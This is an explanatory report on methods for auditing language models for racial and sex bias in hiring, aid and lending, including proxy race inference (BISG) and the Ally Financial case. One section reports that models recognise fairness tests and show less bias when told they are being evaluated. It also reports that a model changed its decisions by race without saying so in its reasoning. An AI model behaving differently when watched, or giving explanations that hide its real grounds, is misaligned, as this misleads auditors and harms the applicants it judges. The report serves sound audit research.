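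*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of dialect and stated identity on two newer open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models had to complete sentences from Wikipedia on sensitive subjects such as religion and politics. When users said that they were Black, the models refused more often and their answers were less similar to the original text. When the request was in African American English, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to the original, but they were also more negative in tone. Haq and Saldías signalled the dialect with a single sentence, drafted with a language model's help. That sentence included a casual request for help that the plain control prompt lacked, so some of the effect may come from friendliness or informality.

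The two studies don't contradict each other. Hofmann and colleagues asked models to judge a speaker, and Haq and Saldías asked models to help one. A model could readily complete a dialect speaker's sentence and also rate the speaker as less employable.

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between cues for religion. Llama 3.1 8B declined to choose a stereotyped answer about someone described as Muslim or named Mohammed, but chose one about a person who prays five times a day. Across the open-weight models tested, bias on ambiguous questions was more than six times higher with indirect descriptions than with stated identities. The researchers dropped race from the test because human annotators couldn't agree on which descriptions signalled it.

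A model can pass a name-swap test and fail a dialect test for at least three reasons. It may not recognise the names, its training may have covered names and labels but not dialect, or it may react to the wording itself. The third looks more like disparate impact than disparate treatment, because the model marks down non-standard English whoever writes it. A tester can help separate these explanations by stating the applicant's race in both versions and changing only the dialect.

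### Removing the name

Deleting names from a résumé leaves other cues in place, so models could still infer race and sex from the redacted teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues studied. Young and Matthews cite another study in which demographic identity leaked from the prose of de-identified résumés across nine open-weight models.

Several weak clues can together be strong evidence of an applicant's group. Suppose applicants are split evenly between groups A and B, and a redacted résumé contains three details that are each twice as common in group B as in group A. If the details occur independently within each group, the odds that the applicant belongs to group B rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. The details could be a college, a neighbourhood and a club membership, none of which would look revealing to the person redacting the résumé.

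Some texts reveal more than others about the writer's race and sex. The dialogue histories that Tonneau and colleagues used covered subjects such as email and choosing a desk, and the models identified fewer than 2% of the Black people who wrote them as Black. Llama guessed that nearly everyone was White unless the prompt clearly indicated otherwise, so its guesses may understate what it detected. An employer that relies on redaction should test its own redacted applications to measure how well a model can recover race and sex from them. Accurate guesses would show only that the information is available, and the tester would still have to change the remaining details to find out whether the model uses it.

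### Can a swap isolate race?

Treating class or dialect as a contaminant assumes that race is separate from them. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects that assumption in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). The title refers to a comedy sketch, in effect a paired audit with one tester, in which Murphy is made up as a white man and discovers that white people give each other things for free.

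Kohler-Hausmann accepts that an experimenter can change the signs of race, as Murphy did and as a name-swap test does, but she objects that the signs aren't race. She regards race as a social category, in which a name or a skin colour matters because of the history and social relations attached to it. She therefore thinks it makes little sense to imagine the same person with a different race and everything else unchanged, and that a test that changes only the sign does not measure the effect of race.

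Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to algorithms in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). Many fairness methods use a diagram in which sex causes other variables, such as occupation. Such a diagram assumes that those effects could change without changing what sex means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If being a woman partly consists of being expected to look after children, a career gap for childcare is not simply a separate fact to hold constant.

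This affects how testers build their pairs. Gaebler and colleagues replaced historically Black colleges in their applications. That removed a confounder if race is a separate attribute, but if Kohler-Hausmann is right, it may have removed part of what they wanted to study. No statistical procedure can settle which description is correct.

In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow had already proposed a way to keep using such experiments. They treat race as a combination of elements, including skin colour, name, dialect, neighbourhood and class, some of which a researcher can change. One of their designs exposes a decision-maker to a single element, as name-swap and dialect tests do. Another compares people within one racial group who differ in a single element, such as two Black applicants from different neighbourhoods. Consistent with this view,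 Crabtree and colleagues say in their paper on validated names that a name's associations with class may be part of how racial discrimination works and not always a flaw in the experiment.

Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same race sometimes moved outcomes in opposite directions, which fits the idea of race as a bundle of elements better than the idea of race as one detachable attribute. But Sen and Wasow's approach answers only part of the objection. It gives the experimenter something definite to change, but someone still has to decide which elements belong to race, and why treating people differently because of one of them is racial discrimination.

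On Sen and Wasow's view, a tester can claim that replacing these White names with these Black names lowered the score by, say, two points, but not that this is the effect of race. A result of zero likewise applies only to names. Testing several elements of race and reporting each separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, supports a broader claim than averaging them into one figure.

On Kohler-Hausmann's view, the same two points can be evidence of discrimination, though not a measure of it, as part of an argument that also explains what the names mean socially and why it is wrong to act on them. That argument is short for names in hiring, because an employer has no good reason to score anyone by name. It is longer for dialect, because some jobs, such as editing legal documents, may require standard written English, while others, such as loading trucks, almost certainly don't.

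## Question format, realism and recognition of the test

The third premise is that the test's inputs and questions match real use, and the fourth is that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and many other audits show a model one application at a time and ask for a quick verdict. A recruiter might instead paste in four résumés and ask for a ranking, or add a page about the company's culture. If changes like these alter the gap between groups, an audit of one set-up doesn't reliably predict the gap in another.

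### Rating and ranking requests for aid

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) examined whether question format could explain why audits of the same models disagree. The study used handwritten appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on 1.3 million real crowdfunding campaigns. Names signalled the claimant's race and sex. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

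The models rated Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When ranking claimants instead, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places below White ones, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 places lower, though chance could explain that, and Black claimants did no worse than White ones. The bias therefore clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and the differences were small.

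The format made more difference when the models divided money. When the appeals were identical except for the names, the median model split the $10,000 equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, it split the money equally in only 2% of the tests that varied race, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have split the money equally because they recognised a test, because they were repeating a pattern learned from similar bias tests in their training data, or because that was the right answer to identical requests. Lukk argues that, whichever explanation is correct, comparing identical appeals understates the disparities that the models produce elsewhere.

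Some of the rise from $36 to $121 may be noise. Those figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation raises them, and results vary more when the appeals differ. Lukk did not compare groups of the same race, which would have shown how large a gap arises by chance.

### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran included that comparison when they tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, consumer lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, three proprietary (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). The models rated an application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

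Ranking four copies of one application reveals little, because a sensible model will tie them. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used disguised bundles, in which the four applications differ in quality as well as in the race that the name signals. A balanced layout keeps the two apart. This one, which Lukk used for different situations, works equally well for four applications of different quality, numbered 1 to 4:

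| | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle 1 | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| Bundle 2 | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| Bundle 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| Bundle 4 | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four bundles, each group is assigned to each application once and appears in each position once. A model that ranks only on quality will give every group an average rank of 2.5, and so will a model that always prefers the first applicant listed. The groups' average ranks can differ only if the model responds to the names, even though no prompt shows identical applications side by side.

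The placebo bundles had the same structure, but all four names came from one race and sex, and the researchers assigned the names to arbitrary groups. Any gap between those groups is a false alarm, so the placebo bundles show how often the design produces false alarms.

In the main test, which was fixed in advance, the hiring gap between Black and White applicants did not change direction between rating and ranking. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. These compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men, in each combination of three domains and three formats.

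The researchers then asked whether their data could rule out gaps as large as Lukk's. They ran equivalence tests with margins of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking places, the sizes that Lukk had published. Positive figures favour Black applicants:

| Black–White comparison | Result (95% interval) | A gap of the published size |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | Ruled out |
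| Lending, rating | +0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074) | Ruled out |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points (−0.015 to 0.021) | Ruled out |
| Hiring, ranking | +0.008 places (−0.044 to 0.060) | Ruled out |
| Lending, ranking | Smallest detectable gap 0.132 places | Left open |
| Triage, ranking | Smallest detectable gap 0.232 places | Left open |

(The equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which is why hiring ratings pass although the 95% interval reaches 0.092.)

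A slight preference for Black applicants in the ratings seems more likely than none, at least in hiring and lending. The advantage in those two domains was about half the size that Lukk found, and each gap would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. Several earlier audits also found small advantages for Black applicants.

The hiring ranking result relies on data that the researchers added after their first estimate proved too imprecise. Adding data after seeing a result can bias the conclusion, but the new bundles alone support it, with a gap of 0.005 places and a 90% interval from about −0.045 to 0.055, which lies inside the margin. A more important limit is that Vohra and Ravikiran report this bound only for Black applicants, whereas the ranking penalty in Lukk's study affected Asian claimants.

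The pain management test by Young and Matthews doesn't settle the question about triage, because their models were given one patient at a time and never ranked patients against each other.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. The estimates were in the same directions as Lukk's, with a rating advantage for Black claimants and a ranking penalty for Asian ones, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran suspect that something about the aid appeals, or Lukk's ban on ties, produces the reversal. The ban can't be the whole explanation, because the Asian penalty they recalculated from Lukk's data was larger for appeals that differed (0.075 places), where there are real grounds for an order, than for identical appeals (0.050 places).

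Another study with two formats also found no general reversal. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés from Singapore that had no names but listed languages, hobbies and volunteering that suggested ethnicity and sex. The models compared résumés in pairs and also scored them individually. The overall results favoured Chinese and Caucasian men. Format can still matter for particular groups. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, cites an earlier study in which models preferred women in head-to-head choices but scored men and women about equally when rating each résumé alone.

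### The order of the applications

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised bundles, the application listed first gained 0.11 places on average. In standardised units, this effect was about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that order mattered more than demographics.

Rozado found a clearer order effect when 20 models were forced to choose between two people. In 12 situations being chosen was good, such as for a promotion or a mortgage, and in 12 it was bad, such as for a layoff or an eviction. In the favourable situations that compared men with women, the models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time and the woman 56.4% of the time, so order mattered about as much as sex. The order effect was much weaker or absent in the unfavourable situations, which suggests that the models weren't just naming whoever came first.

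If a model tends to select the option listed first, an audit that always lists one group second could mistake this tendency for discrimination. With selection rates of 57.2% for the first option and 42.8% for the second, the impact ratio would be 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, even if the model ignored group membership. Listing each group first equally often removes this problem from the audit.

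Randomizing the order of résumés in a test doesn't remove order effects from the employer's hiring. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many systems for matching résumés to jobs do better when the right résumé is near the top of the list. If an employer submits applicants in alphabetical order and one group's surnames tend to come later in the alphabet, a preference for résumés near the top could cause disparate impact. A tester can check for this by comparing each group's selection rate under the employer's usual order with its rate under random orders.

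### Whether models recognise the test

Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had answered earlier and asked what the request was for. One version of the question was multiple choice, with "a test of fairness or demographic bias" among the options, and the other was open-ended.

| Content of the ranking request | Tied all four | Fairness test (multiple choice) | Fairness test (own words) |
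|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models clearly recognised the bundles of identical applications as fairness tests, but it is harder to tell whether this recognition caused the ties. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, and they called those fairness tests just as often. Ties may be the right answer when qualifications are identical.

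The two questions give very different results for the disguised bundles. Multiple choice overstates recognition because it suggests the answer. Models chose that answer for 74% of the placebo bundles, which contained no racial contrast. Open answers can understate recognition, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it. Comparing the last two rows is more informative. Models were no more likely to suspect a fairness test when race varied than when it didn't, so they don't seem to have noticed the contrast that the disguise was meant to hide.

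When given single applications, no model identified the request as a fairness test without being asked. With multiple choice, the rate of unprompted identification ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A name-swap test therefore seems harder for models to spot when the two versions are sent in separate requests, as is usual, than when they appear side by side.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by showing them records of tests and of real conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Scores were up to 0.08 lower with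 a fixed set of questions than with a set chosen for each model.

Recognition weakens an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values skew their answers, provides causal evidence that it can, though not from hiring. The researchers began each prompt with a statement that it was part of an evaluation, and the measured bias fell greatly. They infer that the models had not already been treating the prompts as tests, because otherwise the statement would have changed nothing. The drop is evidence against full awareness, but a model that mildly suspected a test could also change its behaviour when told it was right.

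A model can behave differently in a test without being aware that it is being tested. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, had six open-weight models fill in words about people with attributes such as long hair or a moustache. Some prompts read like ordinary text, while others included an instruction, a mention of gender, or both, as benchmark questions often do. In most models, the benchmark-like prompts moved roughly half of the probability from one pronoun to another, usually from "he" to "they". Gao and Kreiss attribute this to differences between bias tests and other text in the training data, and see no need to assume that the models know they are being tested. Some of the shift may have a simpler cause, since filling in a "gendered pronoun" is a different task from filling in a word.

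For a tester, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. A simple check is to run an audit with and without a statement that it is an evaluation. If the statement shrinks the gap between groups, the model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test, and an audit that looks like a test will probably understate the gap in real use. If the gap stays the same, recognising a test may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised the test even without the statement.

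### Realistic context and changes of wording

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took a test that models passed and made it more like real hiring. The models screened real IT résumés with altered names, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With little other context, four open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

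Those three models had been answering only "yes" or "no". When they had to reason first, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in the 10% test because Claude 4 Sonnet had rejected nearly everyone. The gap in a paired audit depends on how many résumés lie near the cut-off, and a stricter standard moves the cut-off, which may explain part of the change. The original gap stayed about the same when the researchers removed diversity language from Meta's page, so that language doesn't seem to explain it.

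Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, without ever mentioning race or gender in its reasoning. Reading a model's explanations therefore can't replace changing the demographic signal and comparing the model's decisions.

The wording of the job advertisement can also have a large effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, six small models rated how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate, from 1 to 10. With inclusive advertisements, Black candidates averaged 8.45 and White candidates 7.16. With advertisements that stressed cultural fit and polish, the averages were 6.25 and 6.16. On average, the second kind of wording removed an advantage for Black candidates without creating a disadvantage. Mistral's model was the exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones.

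Vohra and Ravikiran, by contrast, found that wording made almost no difference in hiring. When they paraphrased their rating and ranking instructions in two ways, the racial gap in ratings changed by 0.02 points or less. In an initial, smaller sample, one paraphrase had seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points, but the applications with Black names happened to be weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording compared with 3.39 for those with White names. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications.

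These results are compatible because the studies changed different things. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the question, while a company description or an advertisement gives the model new information about what the employer wants. Lukk's data show the same distinction for instructions. When the prompt asked who was "most deserving" rather than just asking for funding priorities, the median gap between people who had and had not caused their own hardship rose from $165 to $381.

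The amount of other information about the candidate probably also matters. The job-advert study stated the candidate's race and said that no other background was available, so the model had little else to consider. An advertisement that welcomes underrepresented groups then gives it a fairly natural reason to recommend the job to a Black candidate. Vohra and Ravikiran supplied a full application and signalled race only through the name. But sparse profiles can't be the whole explanation, since Karvonen and Marks used full résumés and still found large effects. They tested older models than Vohra and Ravikiran did, and newer ones might respond less. A result that stays stable under paraphrase is weak evidence that an employer's text is harmless until someone tests that text on the employer's own model.

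### Rules for designing an audit

Several rules follow for anyone auditing a model that people use to make decisions:

- Use the deployed prompt, including the job advertisement, company text and model settings, and change only the applicant's details. Rerun the audit when any of these change.
- Test every format that the system uses, and report each separately. A model that treats groups alike when it rates applications may not do so when it ranks them.
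- Vary the quality of the applications, so that the model has real differences to judge and the test is less obvious. Each group must receive each application equally often. Check this again in every subsample, because Vohra and Ravikiran's false effect came from one that was unbalanced.
- Balance the order of applications across groups, and report the effect of order as a result in its own right.
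- Include a placebo contrast between names from the same group. It would have exposed at once the apparent racial gap that came mostly from one White man's name in Young and Matthews' test of Gemma 3.
- Plant a disparity of the size that matters. The smallest planted gap that Vohra and Ravikiran reliably recovered was 0.25 places, so this check alone could not have shown that they would notice a penalty of 0.067. Planting one in the applications, for example by removing a required qualification from one group's résumés, also tests whether the model's answers respond to differences at all.

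## Inferring race from names and addresses

In an audit, the tester writes the applications and chooses each applicant's race. Testing for disparate impact means comparing selection rates among people who actually applied, and often nobody has recorded their race. Federal rules generally bar US lenders from asking about race when someone applies for a credit card, car loan or student loan, although mortgage lenders have to collect it. Health plans lack the information for most of their members, partly because people fear discrimination if they disclose it (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race, and they are not a random sample (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement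 in the U.S.*). Lenders still have to avoid racial discrimination when they can't ask about race, so regulators and companies estimate it from information they already hold, usually a surname and an address.

### Combining a surname with an address

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It uses two sets of US census tables. One gives the racial make-up of the people with each common surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each neighbourhood. Write r for race, s for surname and g for neighbourhood. The probability that a person has a particular combination of all three is

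P(r, s, g) = P(s) × P(r | s) × P(g | r, s)

No census table provides the last term, which describes where people of one race and one surname live. BISG therefore assumes that surname and location are independent given race, so that P(g | r, s) equals P(g | r). Dividing by the total over all races removes P(s) and leaves

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.04% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents. The probability that the applicant is Black is

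(0.5 × 0.0004) / (0.5 × 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.0001) = 0.8

The neighbourhood may still be mostly White. If the country has five White residents for every Black one, this neighbourhood has four Black residents for every five White ones. An analyst who used that local mix instead of P(g | r) would get 44%, because the calculation would count the small size of the Black population twice, once through the surname and once through the neighbourhood.

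Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies each term by P(f | r), the share of the group that has the applicant's first name. If 0.3% of Black people and 0.1% of White people have that name, the probability that the applicant is Black rises from 0.80 to 0.92. The gain is modest in practice. In a 2018 validation on 279,000 mortgage applications, adding first names raised the estimates' correlation with reported race from 0.71 to 0.75 for Black applicants, according to Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025, *STRATA*).

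The independence assumption is not quite true. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2024) points out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. On Florida's voter rolls, where people report their own race, BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and in nearly half of all counties the shortfall was at least 25%. Greengard and Gelman reduced the errors by adjusting the estimates until they matched both the known number of voters with each surname in each county and the racial make-up of the state's voters.

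The direction of a proxy's error may vary by place. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (Decter-Frain, 2022) found that BISG tended to underestimate the Black share of voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina but overestimated it in California.

The racial make-up of applicants may also differ from that of the general population. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) recommends using the racial make-up of the group under study, if the analyst knows it, instead of national figures. In the example above, the odds that the applicant is Black are 4 to 1. If the ratio of Black to White people among applicants is half the national ratio, the odds drop to 2 to 1 and the probability to 67%.

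### Labels or weights

An analyst can use these probabilities in two ways. Thresholding gives each person a racial label if one probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and drops everyone else. Weighting counts each person partly in every group, so an applicant with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one. The weighted selection rate for a group is

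Σ (probability of membership × outcome) / Σ (probability of membership)

with an outcome of 1 for people selected and 0 for the rest.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses small examples to show how far the results of using a cut-off and weighting can diverge. In one, a rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor neighbourhood has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who knows only the addresses and uses a cut-off of 0.5 labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. This gives a gap of 100 points. Weighting each resident by the probability of belonging to each group, given their neighbourhood, gives the correct gap.

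In their other example, the lender favours B applicants by ten percentage points within each neighbourhood. In the last row of the table, the lender favours A applicants instead, approving 80% of A and 70% of B applicants in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of A and 20% of B applicants in the poor one.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbourhood matters | 40 | 100 | 40 |
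| B favoured within each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| B penalised within each neighbourhood | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Chen and colleagues derive the error of each method in large samples. For weighting, it is

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(membership, outcome | name and address)] / P(membership)

The covariance measures whether group members do better or worse than other people with the same name and address. If they do equally well, weighting is accurate. If B applicants do worse than A applicants with the same name and address, weighting understates the gap, because it spreads their rejections over both groups.

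For thresholding, the formula that Chen and colleagues give simplifies to

thresholded rate − true rate = mΔ₁ − nΔ₂

Here m is the share of people labelled as group members who aren't, and Δ₁ is their selection rate minus that of correctly labelled members. Similarly, n is the share of true members who don't get the label, and Δ₂ is their selection rate minus that of correctly labelled members. When selection depends only on neighbourhood, the 30% of A applicants who live in the poor neighbourhood get the wrong label and have a selection rate 100 points lower, so the estimate for group A is 30 points too high. The estimate for group B is 30 points too low.

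Chen and colleagues studied about 17 million mortgage applications with self-reported race. The public data contain no surnames, so they inferred race from location alone. They found that thresholding overstated the racial gaps in approval, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

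Thresholding, which labels people by their most likely race, doesn't always exaggerate gaps. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) proves that it shrinks the gap when there are two groups in a single location and names affect outcomes only through race. The exaggeration comes from comparing locations. McCartan and colleagues estimated how much higher the Democratic registration rate is among Black voters than White voters in North Carolina, and both thresholding and weighting gave underestimates. The true gap was 54.6 points, while thresholding gave 32.5 and weighting gave 24.1.

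McCartan and colleagues propose an alternative called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Any difference in outcomes between surnames in a neighbourhood must then come from differences in the surnames' racial make-up, so the analyst can solve for the rate in each racial group. BIRDiE estimated the North Carolina gap at 48.5 points. Its assumption is plausible for party registration, but McCartan and colleagues warn that it fails where decision-makers react to names.

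### The range of possible gaps

All these estimates rely on an assumption that analysts can't test with the data. Kallus and colleagues show that names, addresses and outcomes are in general consistent with many different gaps between racial groups, and they argue that analysts should report the whole range.

The last row of the table shows how wide the range of possible gaps can be. The analyst sees 77 approvals among 100 people in the rich neighbourhood, 30 of whom belong to group B. Between 7 and 30 of those approvals went to B applicants, because the 70 A applicants could have received at most 70. In the poor neighbourhood, B applicants could have received none of the 23 approvals, all of them, or any number in between. Group B therefore received between 7 and 53 of the 100 approvals, and the gap could be anything from 86 percentage points in A's favour to 6 in B's.

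When the lender approves everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the range shrinks to a single value of 40 points. Better proxies also narrow the range, because each combination of name and address then contains mostly one group. If the range excludes zero, an analyst can conclude that a disparity exists without any further assumption about how race, names and outcomes are related. In this example the range includes zero, so an analyst who reported a gap of 22 or 54 points would be relying on the assumption behind that estimate as well as the data.

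### Proxy labels in regressions

Regulators and companies often include race in a regression to see whether a racial gap remains after accounting for factors such as age. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested how replacing reported race with BIFSG labels affects the results. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex.

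Of the 433,825 voters who reported being Black, BIFSG labelled 65% Black and 32% White. Mislabelling of this kind should shrink the measured gap in premiums. The true gap was $2.66, with Black voters facing higher premiums than White voters. If everyone faced the average premium for their true racial group, the people labelled Black, about a fifth of whom were White, would face premiums $2.08 above the White average. The people labelled White, who included many Black voters, would face premiums $0.37 above it, so the measured gap would be $1.71.

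But when Xin and colleagues ran the regression on actual premiums, the labels gave a gap of $3.42. When the method mislabelled people, it was more likely to assign them to the group that predominates in their ZIP code. The labels therefore partly recorded where people lived, and premiums tended to be higher in ZIP codes with larger Black populations. Controlling for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment reduced the gap to $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with labels, which was still about 30% too high.

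In small-business lending, the error was in the opposite direction. *Regulatory arbitrage or random errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that BISG could understate racial gaps in loan approval by as much as 43%, according to Chalavadi and colleagues. At that rate, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.7. The study's benchmark was race as judged from images. The two results are compatible because the insurance premiums depended heavily on location, whereas a loan decision can reflect many things about a borrower that a name and address don't reveal.

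### The Ally Financial dispute

The best-known use of BISG was in a case against Ally Financial, which financed car loans through more than 12,000 dealerships. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department alleged that about 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher interest rates than White borrowers. Ally settled for $98 million without admitting the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ally to Pay $98 Million to Settle Claims By CFPB, DOJ* (2013). The settlement included $80 million in compensation for borrowers and an $18 million penalty.

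The following year, the CFPB described its method in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) and published the code. CFPB staff argued that proxies were necessary because checking for discrimination requires data on race, which car lenders are generally not allowed to collect.

Lenders and dealers criticized both the agency's estimates of race and how it used them. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' group, commissioned a study that could not replicate the BISG measure with the published code, according to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021). NADA, the car dealers' association, cited an industry study that found the method overestimated the number of African-Americans by 41%. It also objected that the agency ignored legitimate reasons for price differences, such as a dealer matching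 a competitor's offer. The law firm Orrick (2014) noted that the agency's paper did not explain how the agency made sure it was comparing similar borrowers or how large a gap it would treat as a violation. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Whitepaper issued by CFPB* (2014) questioned whether statistics alone could prove discrimination.

These objections have different consequences. Overestimating the number of Black borrowers would mean compensating too many people, but it doesn't show that the estimated interest gap was too large. Counting White borrowers as Black would usually shrink the estimated gap, unless those borrowers lived in areas where everyone paid more. The objection about business reasons would still apply even with perfect data on race, because it concerns which borrowers the agency should have compared.

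In 2018 Congress and the President disapproved the CFPB's guidance on indirect car lending, according to a note on the agency's archived announcement of the settlement. The disapproval did not end the use of BISG. Greengard and Gelman report that a federal appeals court has since upheld its use in voting rights cases, and draft insurance rules in Colorado propose using BIFSG.

### LinkedIn's private version

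Estimating race for millions of people creates a sensitive dataset, even if many of the estimates are wrong. Badrinarayanan and colleagues designed a system for LinkedIn that measures racial disparities without storing anyone's estimated race. One team at the company holds the probabilities, and the team whose product is being tested holds the outcomes.

The measuring team computes BISG probabilities for each test and adds the answers of the 6% of members who reported their race. It randomly changes about 5% of those answers so that nobody can be sure a given record is true. It also lowers any probability above 0.825, because a probability of 1 would reveal that the member had reported their race.

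Both teams then encrypt their member IDs with their own keys, exchange the encrypted IDs, and encrypt the ones they receive. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so records for the same member match although neither team can read the other's IDs. The product team also encrypts its outcomes in a way that allows addition without decryption, which suits weighting because weighting needs only sums. The measuring team multiplies each encrypted outcome by the member's probabilities, adds up the results for each racial group, and sends back only the totals.

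The system protects members' data, but the estimates have the same statistical bias as any other weighted estimate. Members must also trust LinkedIn, since both teams work there. Airbnb and Meta involved outside organisations in similar systems.

### Proxy inference on a model's logs

An employer could apply these methods to the log of a model that screens job applicants. Résumés include names and often addresses, so the employer could estimate selection rates by race for everyone the model has assessed. Chats often include neither, and when a chatbot has the user's name, it may have only the first name.

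The estimate can be too low or too high, depending on what the model reacts to. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have the surnames X and Y. Group B makes up 80% of the applicants named X and 20% of those named Y, and everyone else belongs to group A. This example ignores addresses for simplicity.

One model reacts only to the surname and passes 50% of applicants named X and 70% of those named Y. The true selection rates are then 54% for group B and 66% for group A. Another model ignores surnames but reacts to something else in the text, such as career gaps or dialect, and passes 50% of B applicants and 70% of A applicants whatever their surname.

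| Model reacts to | True gap | Weighting | Thresholding | BIRDiE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surname | 12 | 12 | 20 | 33 |
| Other text | 20 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

Weighting is accurate if the model reacts only to surnames, because the estimate then uses all the information the model used. McCartan and colleagues similarly argue that weighting is accurate for a manager who reads applications on paper, provided the analyst has all the information the manager relied on. A language model reads the whole résumé, so this condition will rarely hold.

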